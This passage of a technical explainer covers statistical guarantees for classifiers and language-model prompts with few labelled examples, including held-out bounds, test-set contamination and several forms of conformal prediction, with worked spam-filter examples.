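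More pretraining does not remove the second limit. According to *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026), more training tasks make it easier to find a good general procedure, but the model still learns about a new task only from the examples in its prompt. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) gives an error rate for predicting real numbers when pretraining data are plentiful. The leading term shrinks like n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes about eight times as many examples.

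Pretraining data also affect how a model handles a new prompt. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) splits the error into two parts, one from identifying the task and the other from the limited amount of pretraining data. If the pretraining data contain more unusual tasks, the model is better at identifying a task unlike the common ones, but it needs more pretraining data to generalise. This could guide someone who trains a model, but a user cannot calculate a numerical bound from it, because the bounds contain unspecified constants and depend on properties of the pretraining data that the user does not know.

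### A certificate for a prompt with examples

The user can bound the predictor's error rate without any of this theory. A model with a fixed prompt is a single predictor, even if the prompt contains labelled messages. If the user puts twelve messages in the prompt and tests on the other eighteen, the held-out bound applies as before, and is 15.3% if the model makes no errors on them. If the model draws its answers at random, the bound applies to its error rate averaged over that randomness, provided the user takes one answer per test message.

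Many users also choose which examples to show, since some prompts work better than others. The prompt is then a form of sample compression, and the bound must account for the choice of examples, and for their order if the user tries several orders. The table gives the bounds when the model correctly labels all the messages outside the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Chosen before seeing any results | Chosen from the thirty, in a fixed order | Chosen and ordered freely |
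|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.1% | 27.7% | 29.4% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 39.8% | 46.8% |
| 8 | 12.7% | 57.0% | 73.5% |

Showing the model eight examples barely raises the bound if the user takes the first eight from a shuffled list, but choosing the best eight makes the bound vacuous. A user who wants to optimise the selection should do so using only the twelve training messages, not the eighteen test messages.

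A prompt with all thirty messages is, like a retrained model, a new predictor that the test does not cover. *Bound to Disagree* offers a way around this problem if the user also has unlabelled messages, which are usually easy to get. Two predictors can differ in error only on messages that they label differently, so

true error of the new predictor ≤ true error of the tested predictor + probability that the two disagree.

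The user can estimate the last term without correct labels. Suppose the prompt with twelve examples made no errors on the eighteen test messages, and the two prompts disagree on 20 of 1,000 unlabelled messages that the user has not used for anything else. With half of δ for each term, the tested prompt's error is at most 18.5% and the disagreement rate is at most 3.1%, so the error of the prompt with thirty examples is at most 21.6%. This bound is higher than the 15.3% for the tested prompt alone. The method can show that the new prompt is not much worse than the tested one, but not that it is better.

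The paper used this method with much more data to bound the error of large networks by comparing them with simpler stand-ins. On images of handwritten digits, the target network was wrong on 0.5% of new images, and the bounds at 99% confidence ranged from 1.8% to 21.5%, depending on the stand-in. The lowest came from a network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. This kind of stand-in also gave the lowest bound on photographs, 17.4% for a network with a 5.8% error.

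### When the model has already seen the examples

All these bounds require that the thirty examples played no part in pretraining. If the examples and their labels were on a public website and the model memorised them, it will make no errors on them and the binomial bound will be 9.5%, whatever its true error is. Holding the examples out of the prompt does not help, because they are still in the pretraining data.

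Akinwande and colleagues make the strong assumption, which they acknowledge, that the image model was not trained on the images used to choose the prompts. Otherwise their bounds would not be formally valid. They could not check this for CLIP because its training data are not public, so they rely on an analysis by CLIP's makers that found only a small effect from such overlap.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained dozens of language models, with 34 to 344 million weights, on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions of MATH, a widely used mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies, and larger models gained more from the same number. The models people use are much larger than these, so the trend with size is a reason to take contamination seriously for them.

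Pretraining invalidates the bound only if the test messages themselves, or close copies of them, influenced the model's weights. Training on a million other spam messages makes the model a better spam filter, and the bound remains valid because the predictor is still fixed in advance. The same condition applies to the language model used to set a prompt's complexity penalty.

A user who knows how many examples the model could have seen in pretraining can correct for this. Suppose at most ten of the thirty messages were ever public, and whether a message was public had nothing to do with how hard it is to classify. If the model labels all thirty correctly, it has labelled at least twenty unseen ones correctly, whichever those are, which gives a bound of 13.9% on the error rate.

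The hate-speech comments that Madras and colleagues used are publicly available, so Gemini may have been pretrained on them. If it was, both the 46.8% bound and the 11.2% error on new comments could be too low. Private messages, or messages written after Gemini's training data was collected, avoid this problem. Thirty of a user's own emails may therefore support a more reliable guarantee than a much larger public benchmark.

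## Prediction sets calibrated on few examples

A certificate limits how often a predictor is wrong, and with thirty examples the limit is often too high to be useful. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, lets the user choose the error rate instead. It outputs a set of labels that omits the right one with at most the chosen probability, however bad the model is, but a worse model produces larger sets. With two classes, a set can contain "spam", "legitimate", both or neither.

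### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used to train it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets out the steps. Suppose a pretrained filter gives each message a probability of being spam, and the user has thirty labelled messages for calibration and wants prediction sets that contain the correct label 90% of the time.

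1. For each calibration message, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the filter gave to the correct label. A high score means that the filter was badly wrong.
2. Sort the thirty scores and take the 28th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new message, compute the score of each label, and put every label whose score is at most the threshold into the set.

If the threshold is 0.7, a message with a spam probability of 0.9 gets a score of 0.1 for "spam" and 0.9 for "legitimate", so its set contains only "spam". A message with a spam probability of 0.6 gets scores of 0.4 and 0.6, so its set contains both labels.

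The guarantee requires the thirty messages and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and 31 messages picked at random from one mailbox without repeats are also exchangeable, although they are not independent.

The correct label of the new message also has a score, which the user does not know. If no two scores are equal, this score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the 31. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the 28 smallest, which has a probability of 28/31, or 90.3%. Using the 27th smallest calibration score as the threshold would give only 27/31, or 87.1%, although 27 is 90% of 30. For n calibration examples and an allowed miss rate of α, the threshold is the calibration score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.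 The probability that the set contains the correct label, called its coverage, is then at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With eight calibration examples, the rule for a 90% guarantee sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score. There are only eight, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains every label. A 90% guarantee therefore needs at least nine calibration examples, a 95% guarantee 19 and a 99% guarantee 99. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025), which applies the method to language models that choose among candidate answers, shows that in general the set is the whole list of answers whenever α is below 1/(n + 1).

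### Coverage for one calibration set

The 90.3% is an average over calibration sets, but a user has only one set and one threshold. If each score is replaced by the share of all messages that score lower, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage is then the 28th smallest of thirty such shares, so it follows a Beta(28, 3) distribution with mean 28/31. One threshold in twenty covers less than 80.5% of new messages, and 41% of thresholds cover less than 90%.

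The lower figure agrees with the binomial bound for held-out examples. The sets leave out the correct label for the two of the thirty calibration messages with the highest scores, and the 95% bound for two errors in thirty tests is 19.5%. Choosing the threshold from the same thirty scores does not loosen the bound, because the rule fixes the number of misses in advance.

| Calibration examples | Score used as threshold | Average coverage | Coverage that 19 thresholds in 20 exceed | Thresholds below 90% |
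|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 100% (every label) | 100% | 0% |
| 9 | 9th | 90.0% | 71.7% | 39% |
| 18 | 18th | 94.7% | 84.7% | 15% |
| 30 | 28th | 90.3% | 80.5% | 41% |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 84.8% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 90.0% | 88.4% | 48% |

With more calibration examples, coverage falls short of the target by less but not less often, since the share of thresholds with coverage below the target approaches one half. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose setting a minimum coverage and a confidence level instead of an average coverage. To do this, Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, uses as the threshold the smallest score for which the Beta distribution gives the required confidence.

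With thirty calibration examples, the threshold must be the largest of the thirty scores to give 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. Coverage with this threshold falls below 90% with probability 0.9^30, or 4.2%, and averages 96.8%. No threshold taken from thirty scores can guarantee more than 90.5% coverage at this confidence, for the same reason that thirty tests without an error cannot show that an error rate is below 9.5%. Guaranteeing 95% coverage at the same confidence takes 59 examples.

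Zwart simulated a million calibration sets of each size and measured coverage on the next 100 cases, aiming for at least 90% coverage with 90% confidence. With 100 calibration examples, coverage fell below 90% in 41% of simulations with the ordinary threshold and in 9.6% with the corrected one. The correction makes the prediction sets larger, raising the average from 1.41 labels to 1.54 in twelve two-class problems on chemical toxicity. At least 41% of the ordinary sets and 54% of the corrected ones must therefore have contained both labels, which makes them uninformative.

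### Using the same examples for training and calibration

Without a pretrained filter, the user also needs some of the thirty messages for training. If the user trains on twelve and calibrates on eighteen, the threshold is the largest of the eighteen calibration scores, which are likely to be high because the model has trained on only twelve messages. Calibrating on the training messages does not work, because a model usually gives lower scores to messages it has trained on than to new ones. *LATA* (2026) warns of this mistake in work that adapts pretrained models to medical images.

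Full conformal prediction avoids the split by treating the new message as a training example. The user supposes that the new message is spam, trains on all 31 messages, and computes their scores. "Spam" goes into the set if the new message's score is among the 28 smallest. The user then repeats this with "legitimate". When the supposed label is correct, the 31 examples are exchangeable, and so are their scores if the training method ignores the order of the examples. The same argument applies to the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which also redoes its computation for every new input. With two classes and thirty examples, full conformal prediction takes two short training runs per message.

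Full conformal prediction takes far longer with many classes. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, estimated that it would take 500 seconds per image for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They cut this to about 0.03 seconds by discarding unlikely labels first and updating a simple classifier on top of CLIP instead of retraining it. They compared full and split conformal prediction on eleven image datasets, with an average of 16 labelled images per class and a target coverage of 90%. The median set contained 1.8 labels with the full method and 2.1 with the split method, and 69% of the full method's sets contained a single label, compared with 64% of the split method's. The mean size was 2.2 for both because the full method gave larger sets for hard images. With four images per class, the full method's coverage was slightly below 90%. The theorem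 does not strictly apply to their fast version, because updating the classifier only approximates retraining it.

Models that learn from examples in the prompt need no retraining. In *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction*, Deng, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer whose output doesn't depend on the order of the examples. They found that it balanced coverage and set size better than earlier split and full conformal methods. An ordinary language model's answers can change with the order, so the user would have to shuffle all 31 examples at random.

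The drawback of the full method is that the Beta distribution no longer applies. According to *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (2024), a guarantee for a given training set requires further assumptions, such as the stability of the training method. Without them, the 90% coverage is guaranteed only on average over training sets, with no limit on how far below 90% the coverage for one particular set may fall.

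### Cross-validated versions

Cross-conformal prediction uses the same folds as cross-validation, say ten folds of three messages. For each fold, it trains a model on the other nine and compares the new message's score with the scores of the three held-out messages. This gives thirty comparisons, so every message is used for both training and calibration. The ten models are trained on overlapping data, which makes a finite-sample guarantee hard to prove. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) notes that in practice the coverage is often accurate and the sets are smaller than with a single split.

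In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) proved a coverage guarantee for a related method that predicts numbers. The older jackknife records how far each of the thirty leave-one-out models misses the example it left out, then places an interval of about that size around the prediction of the model trained on all thirty. The jackknife's coverage can drop to zero for some learning methods. The jackknife+ instead places each miss around the prediction of the leave-one-out model that made it. Its coverage is proven to be at least 1 − 2α for a target of 1 − α, or 80% for a target of 90%, although *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reports that it typically reaches 90%.

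*Aggregation in conformal e-classification* (2026) studies a version of cross-conformal prediction without this gap between theory and practice. It uses e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1, like the gambler's wealth in the betting bounds. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on each other, so the training data can overlap. By Markov's inequality, the right label's e-value reaches 10 at most 10% of the time, so a user who leaves out every label with an e-value of 10 or more keeps the right label at least 90% of the time.

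With thirty examples, hardly any label can be excluded from the prediction set. The e-values of a fold's m messages and the new one average at most 1, so none of them can exceed m + 1. With ten folds of three, the limit is 4, which is too low to exclude a label, so every set contains both labels. With three folds of ten, the limit is 11, and a label is excluded only if its e-value is close to 11 in all three folds.

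### Calibration borrowed from related tasks

Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, took the missing calibration data from other tasks. They trained one model to score labels after seeing a few examples of a task, and a second to predict the threshold from those examples. They then measured the error in the predicted thresholds on further tasks and shifted all thresholds by the same amount to correct for it. The table compares their sets with those from full conformal prediction, which used the same scoring model but set the threshold using only the new task's examples.

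| New task | Examples | 95% target: own threshold | 95% target: borrowed | 90% target: own threshold | 90% target: borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ten classes | 16 per class | 10 labels | 3.80 | 4.22 | 2.85 |
| Relations between names in a sentence, ten classes | 16 per class | 10 labels | 1.65 | 1.84 | 1.39 |
| Activity of a molecule (width of interval) | 16 in total | infinite | 3.44 | 3.28 | 2.62 |

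The first two tasks had a separate threshold for each class. At 95%, a threshold needs at least 19 examples, so with sixteen the prediction sets contained every label. At 90%, the threshold is the largest of the sixteen scores, which gives an average coverage of 16/17, or 94%. Fisch and colleagues also measured 94%, so borrowing helps partly by avoiding this rounding.

Like the other guarantees for future tasks, this one holds on average over tasks, so the coverage on a particular task may be far below the target.

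### Sets of words and answers

A language model that predicts the next word chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them get a tiny probability. A common score adds up the probabilities of all tokens from the most likely one down to the correct one. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this score gave sets averaging 847 tokens for Gemma-2B. Masking part of the vocabulary and adjusting the probabilities before scoring reduced the average to 4.3 tokens, with a measured coverage of 89.7%.

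Open-ended questions have no fixed list of answers, so *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) samples several answers from the model and builds the prediction set from those. If no sampled answer is right, no threshold can put a correct answer in the set. The paper keeps such questions in the calibration set, because without them the calibration questions would be easier than the ones the model will later be given.

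### What the average hides

Suppose a filter gives each message a random spam probability, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Conformal prediction sets the threshold at about 0.9, so the 80% of messages with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 get both labels. The other 20% get a single label, which is right half the time. Total coverage is therefore 90%, as promised, even though the single labels are no better than random guesses.

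A good filter can produce empty sets instead. If its more probable label is right 95% of the time, a 90% target puts the threshold below 0.5, and messages with a spam probability near one half get an empty set. Zwart points out that with two classes, a given pair of thresholds can produce double sets or empty sets, but never both. He recommends measuring how often the single-label sets are wrong on a second labelled sample that wasn't used for calibration. The binomial bound applies to that number of errors.

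Coverage can also differ between groups. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the sets always contain the right label for the first group and never for the second, the overall coverage is 90%. With language models, easy prompts may get more coverage than the target and hard prompts less, according to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026). Exact coverage for every input is impossible without strong assumptions.

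If the user can name the groups in advance, a separate threshold for each group restores the guarantee, but each group then needs at least nine examples of its own. With three groups of ten messages, each group's threshold is its largest score, and one such threshold in twenty covers less than 74% of its group. Separate thresholds for each class have the same requirement. If only six of the thirty messages are legitimate, the threshold for "legitimate" is infinite, so every prediction set contains that label and the filter can never block a message.

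### When the source of the data changes

If the new messages come from a different source than the calibration messages, the 31 are no longer exchangeable and no coverage is guaranteed. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues tested the effect on 1,503 wind-tunnel measurements of aircraft wing noise. They calibrated intervals for a 90% target, then sampled the test measurements so that some conditions were more common than in the calibration data. The average coverage fell to about 82%.

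Weighting the calibration examples can correct the loss of coverage when new data has a different mix from the calibration data. If newsletters make up 20% of the user's old mail and 60% of the new mail, each newsletter in the calibration set counts three times and every other message counts half. The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration messages at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight, where the total includes the new message's weight. In the wind-tunnel test, weights computed from the known change brought coverage back to about 90%.

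With few examples, weighting soon leaves too little data to set a useful threshold. Suppose six of the thirty messages are newsletters with a weight of 3 each, and the weights of the others add up to 12. A new newsletter adds 3 to this total of 30, so it holds 9.1% of the weight, and the threshold has to be the largest score. If newsletters made up 80% of the new mail, a new one would hold 11.8% of the weight. That is more than the 10% of cases the sets may miss, so every newsletter would get both labels.

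The weights also have to be right. Users can estimate them from unlabelled messages, but the method assumes that only the mix of messages has changed and that the same message would still get the same label. For sources that drift over time, Angelopoulos and Bates describe a variant that gives recent examples more weight, which reduces the effective sample size.

Bounds on a predictor's error also assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose a filter is wrong on 40% of newsletters and 10% of other mail. If newsletters grow from 20% to 60% of the mail and nothing else changes, its error rises from 16% to 28%. A bound from held-out examples, PAC-Bayes or sample compression applies only to the 16%. Adding the total variation distance between the two sources corrects any of these bounds. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the sources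 give to any event, so the error rate cannot rise by more than that. If at most 5% of the new mail is of a kind the old source never produced and the rest is unchanged, a bound of 9.5% becomes 14.5%. In the newsletter example, the distance is 40 percentage points, so the corrected bound would be useless.

If people start to label the same messages differently, for example because they now count newsletters as spam, the old labels become unreliable and weighting them does not help, so the user needs new ones. Nine new labels are enough to set a new 90% threshold, although one in twenty thresholds set from nine labels covers less than 72% of messages.
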